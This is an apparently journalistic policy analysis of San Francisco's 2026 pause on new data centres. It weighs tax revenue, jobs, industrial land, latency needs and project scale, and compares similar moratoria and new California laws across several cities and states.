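The taxes in the table's last row shrink as the servers age, unless the operator replaces them. Santa Clara's low property tax receipts suggest that the real figures could be smaller than the table's. But the table leaves out the franchise fee, sales tax, the city's tax on business revenue and any one-time fees. San Francisco's planners suggested charging data centres the fees that housing and other developments pay, according to The San Francisco Focal. Such fees have raised only modest sums in Santa Clara, where data centres paid $3.9 million towards affordable housing from 2019 to 2025. A new 50-megawatt site there would also pay the utility about $30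 million, but that money goes towards expanding the grid.

San Francisco spends about $16 billion a year, so even the higher estimate would not change its finances much. Data centres look most lucrative in Loudoun County, Virginia, which collects about $895 million a year from them, nearly as much as its operating budget, according to *Big Tech Lost in Monterey Park* (2026), an article from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank. But Loudoun has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres and taxes their computers at about four times California's basic rate.

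The extension itself costs the city very little tax revenue. The Dogpatch developer was very unlikely to open a building by October 2027 anyway. NOVVA's remaining 27 megawatts might bring in up to $4 million a year under the colocation assumptions, but the company planned to add them gradually through 2028.

### Jobs

A San Francisco resident named Marie told CBS News on the day of the October vote that running a data centre provides "very, very few jobs." In Virginia, the state legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reported in 2024 that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 full-time workers. Building one takes 12 to 18 months and about 1,500 workers at the busiest point.

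A data centre with the same floor area, proposed in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, would have drawn 50 megawatts. At that power density, the Virginian figures work out to about one permanent job and 30 peak construction jobs per megawatt. On that basis, the Dogpatch project would employ about 50 people once it opened, not counting the tenant's office staff, and NOVVA's expansion would add about 27 permanent jobs.

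The building trades unions oppose a permanent ban because of the construction jobs. Fifteen hundred jobs matter to electricians and pipefitters even if they last only a year, and operators keep hiring such workers to refit the building as equipment changes. But a block of flats or a factory on the same land would also need builders, so the city loses construction work only if nothing else is built there.

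Other industrial businesses usually need far more staff than data centres. Nestory Park advertises a 160,000-square-foot project in San Francisco. A food manufacturer or repair company would employ about 270 people in a building that size, if it had one worker for every 600 square feet, a rough planning assumption. A data centre would employ about 30 at Virginia's ratio of workers to floor area, or 50 at one per megawatt. The comparison assumes that some other business wants the building and can afford the rent. But a data centre site can also stand idle, with no jobs, after the city approves it. At 400 Paul Avenue, a decade passed between approval and the first servers.

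### Land for making and mending things

San Francisco reserves some of its industrial land for production, distribution and repair (PDR) businesses, such as printers, caterers, car mechanics and delivery depots. The zoning keeps out housing and large offices, which can usually pay more for land. The city wants PDR businesses partly because they pay people without a college degree better than shops do.

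The policy has not stopped the decline. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Interim Zoning Controls* (2025) reports that PDR jobs fell from a peak of 33 per cent of the city's total to 10 per cent, and attributes the fall to competition for land and to rents that are high for the Bay Area. Data centres cannot have caused much of that, since the city has so few large ones. But they would add to the competition, because a company installing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment can easily outbid a mechanic for a building.

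The supervisors had already had this argument about AI companies in December 2025. Jackie Fielder and Shamann Walton wanted to require a conditional use authorization for any new laboratory in one type of PDR district, much of it in the Mission. In their resolution, they complained that some laboratories were really offices and that others used AI in ways that "eliminate the jobs that PDR zoning seeks to maintain".

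San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the committee split the proposed laboratory controls in two. The full Board adopted the controls on outdoor engineering and development laboratories the next day, but the committee postponed those on indoor, office-like laboratories without setting a new date. The adopted controls expire in June 2027, four months before the pause does. The Board also asked planners to study whether to limit the size or number of laboratories.

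*Fielder tries, and fails, to ban research labs in the Mission* (2025), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, said that the original plan would have sent "a chilling message to the entire nation" about innovation and jobs. Fielder had proposed case-by-case permission, not a ban. GrowSF's *Board Bans Redevelopment of Warehouses* (2026) also criticised the Board for permanently protecting warehouse-heavy industrial areas.

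These votes suggest that the supervisors will approve narrow restrictions on technology companies on industrial land, but hesitate over any that would cover ordinary AI offices. Data centres are easier to restrict than those offices because they take up land but bring few jobs. In their November report, the planners said data centres suited industrial areas better than shopping streets, where they would replace busier businesses, but could still compete with the businesses that PDR zoning protects.

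### Do AI companies need computers nearby?

The technical argument for local data centres is that they reduce latency, the delay between sending a request to a computer and getting a reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 124 miles per millisecond (a thousandth of a second), and a signal has to go both ways, so every 62 miles of distance adds at least about one millisecond of delay.

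| Data centre in | Distance from San Francisco | Shortest round trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Santa Clara | 40 miles | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Phoenix | 650 miles | 10 milliseconds |
| Memphis | 1,800 miles | 29 milliseconds |
| New York | 2,570 miles | 41 milliseconds |

Real delays are longer, often by half or more, because cables do not run straight and network equipment takes time to pass signals on. Even so, a chatbot often needs several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, so few users would notice whether it ran in Santa Clara or Phoenix. Films are less sensitive to delay than The Frisc's comparison with New York implies, because a player downloads several seconds of video ahead. Streaming companies keep copies near their viewers largely to avoid sending the same film across the country thousands of times.

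Companies can train AI models almost anywhere. The chips need to be close to one another because they constantly exchange results, but the engineers can work far away, since they only have to send instructions and data and check progress. A 30-millisecond delay in their connection makes no difference to a job that runs for months. San Francisco's AI companies already train models on machines in other states.

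Some work does benefit from machines nearby:

- **Testing hardware.** Engineers who are developing chips or cooling systems need to plug things in, measure them and replace broken parts.
- **Robotics.** A robot makes its fastest corrections with its own computer, but it may send camera images to a larger model on a server and wait for a plan.
- **Live conversation.** People usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns when they talk, so a voice assistant has little time to spare.

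Servers in Santa Clara are close enough for robots and voice assistants, because moving them into San Francisco would cut the signal's travel time through the cable by less than a millisecond. Only hardware engineers gain much from having servers within a short walk, and the pause lets a company keep a server room in its own building.

The clearest local example is a data centre planned for Oakland. KTVU's *Developer unveils plans for AI data center in Oakland* describes a 20,000-square-foot site in a former Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory supercomputer building that would serve AI and robotics companies on a campus a block away. The developer, Behring Companies, promoted it as a way to get companies to set up and hire in Oakland, an argument more about attracting tenants than about reducing latency.

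San Francisco's pause would block a small shared site like that one. The case for an exemption is strongest for such sites, because a start-up that cannot afford its own server room might miss them. The planners' idea of treating data centres of five megawatts or less inside other buildings as accessory uses would largely solve the problem.

### A heavy blow to the industry?

World Journal called the November extension a heavy blow to the city's AI industry, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is very hard to believe given how small the affected projects are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September 2026.

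| San Francisco site | Power | Compared with Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOVVA now | 9 MW | 1% |
| NOVVA's planned expansion | 27 MW | 3% |
| Dogpatch proposal | 49.5 MW | 5% |
| Expansion and Dogpatch together | 76.5 MW | 8% |

The local figures may include power for cooling, in which case the real percentages are slightly lower. The Pacific Research Institute counts 58,000 megawatts of data centres under construction across the United States, and San Francisco's two projects equal 0.13 per cent of that. According to CBS News' *Retired engineer sounds alarm over Google's San Jose research facility*, one Google research site in San José has a planned 250-megawatt substation, which is more than three times the power of San Francisco's two projects combined.

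The pause is therefore too small to slow AI development measurably, even if the Board extends it to October 2028. It also does not stop companies with offices in San Francisco from using data centres elsewhere.

The possible effect on the office market deserves more attention, because AI companies have helped downtown recover from the pandemic. World Journal reports that supporters of data centres argue that allowing some would strengthen this recovery. But the AI companies came even though the city had not opened a large new data centre for about two decades, so they evidently chose San Francisco for other reasons, such as its engineers and investors. World Journal names no company that plans to leave or rent less space because of the pause.

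A moratorium could still deter companies by making the city seem hostile, though this effect is hard to measure. GrowSF gave the same warning during the debate over laboratories, and AI companies were still driving demand for offices 11 months later. But the Board had adopted only the narrower controls by then, so this is weak evidence of how companies would react to a permanent ban.

The most concrete risk downtown is to the closed SF Centre mall. The deal for its former Bloomingdale's might be worth about $40 million, according to iXBT, or roughly $115 per square foot. The plan included offices as well as servers. The planners' objection that data centres replace busier uses does not apply to a building that has stood empty since January. If the pause drives the buyer away and no one else comes forward, the city will have lost a possible use for the building, though the buyer had not yet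 agreed to a purchase.

### Where refused projects go

A developer turned away from San Francisco will have difficulty building nearby. Oakland, Gilroy, Morgan Hill and Fairfield had pauses in place by mid-November, and Santa Clara's grid has no spare capacity. San José is the main alternative, with about 20 data centres operating, six under construction and five awaiting approval. But its mayor and four council members proposed a temporary pause in November, KALW reported.

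Developers were keeping many projects out of California before cities began to refuse them. The state has about 5 per cent of the country's data centre capacity, and its share could fall to 1 per cent if developers build what they have planned elsewhere, according to a San Francisco Chronicle analysis republished by Government Technology. Industry experts blamed expensive electricity and long waits for a grid connection.

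The Pacific Research Institute uses Monterey Park as a warning. The developer HMC StratCap had paid $39 million for a site there and planned a 50-megawatt data centre. After the city turned against the project, the company withdrew its application in April 2026. Its parent company redirected the money to a data centre in Sydney, but the parent is Australian, so Sydney was a natural place for it to invest. Customers wanting servers near Los Angeles would probably look for space elsewhere in the western United States.

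When a project moves, its tax payments, jobs, noise and diesel exhaust move with it. People near the new site may be better or worse able to cope with the noise and exhaust. A data centre in open country may have no close neighbours, but one in another state may have generators without the exhaust controls that the Bay Area requires. A data centre in Phoenix would need more water or electricity for cooling than one in San Francisco. Refusing a project protects the Bayview from new generators and keeps capacity free on San Francisco's power lines, but it reduces the total harm only if the developer never builds the data centre or builds it where it does less harm.

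## How have other places handled the same question?

Most Californian cities that restricted data centres in 2026 started as San Francisco did, with a 45-day pause while staff worked on permanent rules. San Francisco's pause is broader than many because it applies to data centres of any size, while Seattle and Minneapolis stopped only large projects. San José drafted standards, and Monterey Park banned data centres altogether. Few of the pauses have ended, so it is too early to judge most of them by their results.

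The campaign group Food & Water Watch counted at least 26 pauses, bans and resolutions that Californian local governments passed or proposed between June and late October, according to San Jose Inside's *San Jose, Santa Clara Avoid Moves Taken by Other CA Cities*. The table lists the main types of measure, including two from other states.

| Place | Date | Size threshold | Main exemptions | Duration |
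| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 6 October 2026 | None | Accessory uses, repairs that add no capacity | To October 2027 |
| Oakland | 6 October 2026 | None | Server rooms that serve a building's main use | To October 2027 |
| San Diego | October 2026 | None reported | None reported | 45 days, extendable to nearly two years |
| Seattle | 9 June 2026 | Over 20 megavolt-amperes | Expansions of up to 20 megavolt-amperes | 365 days |
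| Minneapolis | 21 May 2026 | Over 350,000 square feet | Smaller sites | Six months |
| Humboldt County | Second half of 2026 | None | Sites under 15 MW that make all their own renewable power | 45 days, with about a year expected |
| Pittsburg | 26 October 2026 | None reported | First phase of an approved project | 45 days |
| Gilroy | 14 September 2026 | None reported | Amazon's approved project | To 3 September 2027 |
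| Monterey Park | 20 April 2026 | None | None reported | Permanent ban |
| San José | Vote due 8 December 2026 | 20 MW | Smaller sites | Permanent standards |
| Santa Clara | Review under way | Not yet set | Not yet set | New policy expected by end of 2027 |

### Oakland and San Diego

Oakland's pause is stricter than San Francisco's in some ways. According to Legal 500, Oakland's definition of a data centre includes its generators and electrical substations, so the city could refuse a substation even if the developer applied for it separately. Oakland also bars permits and licences for operating a data centre, not just for building one. An existing operator could therefore have trouble renewing a city licence, whereas San Francisco's pause affects existing operators only if they want to expand.

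Companies had already asked Oakland about building data centres, including one inside a downtown office building, and KTVU reports that those proposals are now on hold. At the November hearing, a West Oakland group said that about 73 per cent of the more than 400 residents it surveyed wanted a full ban. The group opposes data centres, so its figure is a poor guide to opinion across the city.

San Diego acted within about a week of hearing that a developer might put a 400-megawatt data centre on Navy land. The mayor signed an executive order, and the council then backed a 45-day moratorium. City staff have 180 days to bring preliminary recommendations, so the council will have to extend the moratorium if it wants the pause to last until staff finish their study.

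The council also told staff what it wanted the study to produce. KPBS lists amendments by Councilman Sean Elo-Rivera that call for only clean, renewable energy, union labour during construction, no costs for residents, and a minimum distance from schools, parks and child care centres. These instructions make the staff's job easier, but they also settle some of the main questions before anyone has studied them.

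### Seattle, Minneapolis and Humboldt County

Seattle's moratorium covers only data centres with an electrical capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, which for a data centre is roughly 20 megawatts. City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) also lets data centres already operating apply to add up to 20 megavolt-amperes. The council noted that the city's existing sites were small and all downtown, and that businesses, hospitals and public agencies needed them.

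Unlike San Francisco's pause, Seattle's moratorium covers large data centres even when they are accessory uses. A company in Seattle could not avoid the moratorium by describing a 30-megawatt server hall as a minor part of its offices.

Seattle's ordinance also sets a timetable. The city's electric utility had to propose rates by 1 July 2026, and its water utility by 30 October. Zoning rules are due in January 2027 and a plan for community benefits in February. The council expects to vote on the zoning by March, about three months before the moratorium ends.

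Minneapolis's council voted 8 to 5 to pause new data centres larger than 350,000 square feet for six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026). Smaller ones could still go ahead downtown, where offices had emptied during the pandemic. Mayor Jacob Frey said that a data centre could help the city recover lost tax revenue if it had little effect on water and energy supplies.

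Floor area is a weak measure of what Minneapolis wanted to study, such as energy and water use. The data centre proposed in Monterey Park would have drawn about 50 megawatts in 250,000 square feet. At that density, a building just under Minneapolis's limit could draw 70 megawatts, more than the Dogpatch proposal.

Humboldt County, on California's north coast, exempts data centres that use less than 15 megawatts and generate all of it on site from renewable sources. The on-site requirement makes this exemption much narrower than it sounds. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so running a 15-megawatt data centre day and night would take batteries and around 60 megawatts of panels. The panels would cover about 300 acres, compared with four acres for the Dogpatch site in San Francisco.

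One Humboldt supervisor, Michelle Bushnell, asked why the county needed a moratorium when any data centre already had to go through a public permit process. The county's planning director said there had been no recent applications, though he had spoken to an interested party, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Humboldt County pauses new data centers, but leaves an exception* (2026). San Francisco is in almost the same position and would have the same weakness in a lawsuit.

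If San Francisco had borrowed one of these designs, its own projects would have fared quite differently:

| Rule | NOVVA's extra 27 MW | Dogpatch, 49.5 MW | A new 5 MW shared site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Seattle | About 20 MW could proceed | Stopped | Could proceed |
| Minneapolis | Could proceed | Could proceed if under 350,000 square feet | Could proceed |
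| Humboldt County | Unclear for expansions | Stopped | Only with its own renewable power |

Seattle's rule would have stopped the largest proposal in San Francisco and still let start-ups share a small server room. But it would also have let NOVVA more than triple its capacity in a neighbourhood whose pollution was one of the main reasons for the pause.

### Pittsburg and Gilroy

Residents often ask for a pause because of one project, then find that the pause comes too late to stop it. In November 2024, the council in Pittsburg, in the East Bay, approved the first phase of a data centre by the developer Avaio. Opponents say the council called it a technology park and that people only began to learn what it was in June 2026. A resident living opposite said it was a 99-megawatt project with 39 generators.

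The council's moratorium does not affect that first building but could stop the second and third. KTVU's *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium* describes a meeting where residents called the measure useless and police escorted protesters out. It may well be useless for people across the street, but stopping two of the three buildings could still spare them a lot of noise and exhaust. San Francisco is treating NOVVA much the same way.

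Gilroy's moratorium came too late to stop the Amazon data centre that prompted it. The city's community development director had already approved the project without a vote by the planning commission or the council. Amazon had also sent the city a pre-application for another data centre. City staff said a formal application would probably be rejected during the moratorium, according to the Gilroy Dispatch's *Gilroy City Council adopts moratorium on new data centers*.

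A month before the moratorium, Gilroy's council also voted to require more public outreach and a planning commission review for any project that needs an environmental impact report. These requirements may matter more than the moratorium in the long run, because they will outlast it and they address the complaint that nobody consulted the neighbours.

### San José and Santa Clara

San José initially rejected a moratorium. On 10 June a council committee told staff to write uniform standards, and the resulting draft applies to data centres and other projects that draw 20 megawatts or more. CBS News' *San Jose may pause data center approvals* reports that it would:

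- require carbon-neutral electricity;
- ban open-loop cooling;
- require the cleanest backup generators;
- limit noise, water and energy use, and monitor all three;
- require trained workers and union-level wages.

The City of San José's draft *Data Center and other Large Energy-Use Projects* defines a data centre as a business that mainly rents servers to others, and puts firms that use the power for their own products in a separate category. The draft covers both, so San José avoids the argument San Francisco could face over whether its pause applies to an AI company that fills a warehouse with its own machines.

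San Jose kept approving data centres while it wrote standards for them. In October the council voted 8 to 0 to uphold approval of a data centre inside a building that the chip company Nvidia uses, rejecting an appeal led by labour groups. A few weeks later Mayor Matt Mahan and four council members proposed halting approvals until the standards were in force. They said that approving projects before then would betray the residents who had helped to write the standards.

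KALW reported on 12 November that San José's council would vote on the halt the following week. The council is due to vote on the standards on 8 December, with another reading on 15 December. The city also has a better argument for urgency than San Francisco. CBS News reported 11 data centre applications under review in San José, while the city's own list shows six.

Santa Clara considered a moratorium too, but chose to tighten its rules on water and air pollution. A pause there would have stopped very little, because the city's electric utility already turns away new data centres.

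### What California now requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data centre laws on 21 September 2026, 15 days before San Francisco's vote. He had vetoed a water disclosure bill the year before because he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules on the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills to regulate data center industry, criticizes Trump for inaction* (2026). Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

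Two of the laws, SB 886 and AB 2383, require the state's utilities regulator to write special electricity rates and connection rules for data centres by 1 January 2028. These are meant to make data centres pay for the power lines and power plants they need, and for a larger share of wildfire costs. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), AB 2383 lets an operator pay less for new generation if it has its own zero-emission supply. A third law, SB 1168, only requires the regulator to assess which kinds of rates would make data centres pay a reasonable share.

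The strictest terms in GovBuddy's *SB 886* (2026) apply to data centres that sign up in 2027 or later to take power directly from the high-voltage transmission network. The developer pays for the upgrades and gets some of the money back only as the data centre brings the utility revenue. The yearly refund cannot exceed 75 per cent of the utility's net transmission revenue from that customer. If a developer paid $40 million and that net revenue were $4 million a year, the refund would be at most $3 million a year, and full repayment would take more than 13 years.

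An operator that leaves within ten years, or never uses as much power as it promised, must pay an exit fee that covers the missing revenue. These terms may not apply to NOVVA, because PG&E supplies 400 Paul Avenue through local 12-kilovolt circuits. The law covers PG&E and other private utilities, so San Francisco would have to write its own terms if its public utility sold the power.

AB 2469 stops a city from approving a new data centre, or an expansion that raises its peak water use, until the developer has submitted a water supply assessment and its plans for saving water. From 2028 the developer must also explain how the site would cut its use in each stage of a drought. The developer pays for any new pipes, storage or treatment, and must estimate how many workers it will need, their wages and how many live locally. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026) sets no minimum size.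 Its companion, AB 2619, requires operators to report how much water they use and where it comes from when they apply for a business licence or permit. GovTech describes AB 2619 as covering existing sites, so it could give San Francisco the figures its planners lacked.

SB 887 removes the routine exemptions from environmental review for data centres. It also prevents developers from avoiding review by designing a data centre to fit the zoning so closely that officials must approve it without a study, as one developer in Imperial County tried to do. The law keeps the exemptions for publicly owned facilities, research sites at private universities and telephone companies' equipment, some of which San Francisco's pause would stop.

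Developers who want faster court review must meet a long list of conditions. Those in GovBuddy's copy of the law include batteries or other zero-carbon storage that can run the whole site for four hours, recycled water or waterless cooling, and a binding agreement with community groups. Within five years, the site must match its electricity use with zero-carbon supply hour by hour, and three-quarters of that supply must be new. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition called the requirements "virtually impossible", according to KPBS's *New California law requires environmental analysis before data centers can be built* (2026). If Boender is right, few developers will use the faster route, but the others can still take the ordinary one.

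AB 1577 requires operators to report their power use, the fuel their generators burn and other details to the state every year. A developer applying to a city must also estimate the site's yearly energy use and its noise at the loudest point on the boundary. The law doesn't cover sites under 10 megawatts, so NOVVA's nine-megawatt first phase may not be covered until the site expands.

The state will publish the operators' reports only as anonymous totals, so residents of Paul Avenue will not be able to learn from them how long the generators next door ran. But GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) shows that the law leaves other disclosure rules in force, so San Francisco could still require each site to publish its own figures.

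None of the seven laws determines where data centres should go or how many a neighbourhood should have. AB 2469 states that a city does not have to approve a project just because the developer has met the law's conditions. Sam Uden of Net Zero California, a group that supported the laws, argued in KPBS's *State senator says new data center laws will protect consumers* (2026) that strong protections make moratoria unnecessary. His argument is stronger for electricity costs, which the state controls, than for local problems such as five sets of diesel generators on the same street. But even for costs, the new rates are not due until about two and a half months after San Francisco's extension ends.

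### Congress and other states

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has proposed a national moratorium with a 20-megawatt threshold. It would stop the Dogpatch proposal, but not the 10-megawatt building at the Cow Palace or the five-megawatt sites that planners want to treat as accessory uses. It is very unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president. Trump has called data centres "money machines" and signed an executive order in December 2025 to speed up federal permits for them, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*.

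New York has gone further than California. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres while officials study their effects. Texas ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to its grid to check, among other things, who owns them and how much water they need. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill.

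### What replaced the earlier pauses

Monterey Park's pause led to the clearest result, a ban. The city adopted the pause on 21 January 2026 in response to a proposal for a 49.9-megawatt data centre with 14 diesel generators, and extended it in March. On 20 April, 89 days after the pause began, the council unanimously banned data centres and declared them a public nuisance, according to *California Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory. It also put a companion measure on the June ballot. The developer withdrew its application that month.

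A ban is quick to write because it doesn't need detailed standards, such as limits on fan noise. San José will have taken about six months to write its standards if the council keeps to its December dates, and Seattle gave itself nine months. San Francisco's planners have about a year, which should be enough if they start collecting data early.

Neighbouring Montebello's council adopted a 45-day pause in February because of the Monterey Park project, half a mile away. It told staff to draft zoning standards, but the pause ran out in late March. A month later, the inventory listed no extension or replacement. It also listed no project in Montebello, so the lapse may have made no practical difference.

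In December 2025, DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its pause to June 2026, after public opposition had delayed a vote on new rules. Two commissioners wanted a full year, according to CBS News' *DeKalb leaders extend data center moratorium to June*. A developer's application for a million-square-foot data centre was still awaiting a decision at the time.

Imperial County's first pause ended in court, and the county repealed and replaced it on the same day. San Francisco's own experience is more encouraging. Its supervisors turned the temporary controls of 2001 into permanent rules that same year, though those rules went largely unrevised for 25 years.

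### San Francisco's choices for permanent rules

San Francisco can adopt permanent rules as an ordinary zoning law. That would remove the weakest part of its legal position, because such a law needs no finding of an immediate threat.

A size cap would be the simplest rule to understand, but developers tend to build up to a limit. Of the four data centre projects whose power San José lists, three are exactly 99 megawatts, just below the state's 100-megawatt threshold. If San Francisco capped each site at 20 megawatts, it could expect proposals for 19-megawatt sites. A cap on each neighbourhood's total would deal better with this, and with District 10 candidate J.R. Eppler's concern about several small sites adding up.

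The Board also has to decide where data centres may go. Eureka, in Humboldt County, is considering allowing small ones in industrial areas and banning large ones. The same rule in San Francisco would put most of them in the southeast. Seattle's planners are looking at minimum distances between data centres, which would spread them out. San Diego's idea of a minimum distance from schools, if adopted in San Francisco, could rule out much of the Bayview, where there are seven schools in the square mile around 200 Paul Avenue.

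Allowing data centres downtown would reduce demand for industrial land. One developer in San José has applied to build a seven-storey data centre beside three towers with 1,164 homes, so it apparently thinks data centres and homes can be built side by side. San Francisco would need strict limits on night-time noise before it allowed anything similar at the closed mall.

Generator standards would do the most good if the city required operators to clean up their old engines before expanding, since the air district already regulates new ones. San José approved a 49-megawatt research building that is expected to use about 26,000 gallons of water a day. At full power, that would be less than 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 1.8 for ordinary evaporative cooling. San Francisco could therefore set a tight limit on water use without making large projects impossible.

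To protect other customers from the cost of upgrades, the city could refuse a permit until the developer has signed an agreement with PG&E to pay for them. This would cover sites on local circuits, which the strictest state terms leave out. The city could also wait for the regulator's new rates, but would then have to use the second extension.

Several cities want data centres to offer their neighbours benefits. Seattle's list of possible benefits includes affordable housing, day care, trees and the reuse of empty commercial buildings. Such payments could give the Bayview some benefit from a building that employs few local people, but they would not make the air cleaner unless the city spent them on that. California also generally requires a compulsory fee to be in proportion to the harm a project causes. A voluntary agreement can go further, but only if the developer is willing to sign it.

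A ban like Monterey Park's would be the easiest rule to enforce and would protect the most industrial land, but it would also keep out the small shared sites that hardly anyone in San Francisco has objected to. Los Angeles County has considered a narrower ban on hyperscale data centres in the areas it governs directly, but postponed the vote after receiving many public comments. If San Francisco adopted a similar ban and set the threshold at the usual 100 megawatts, it would not stop any of the city's known projects.
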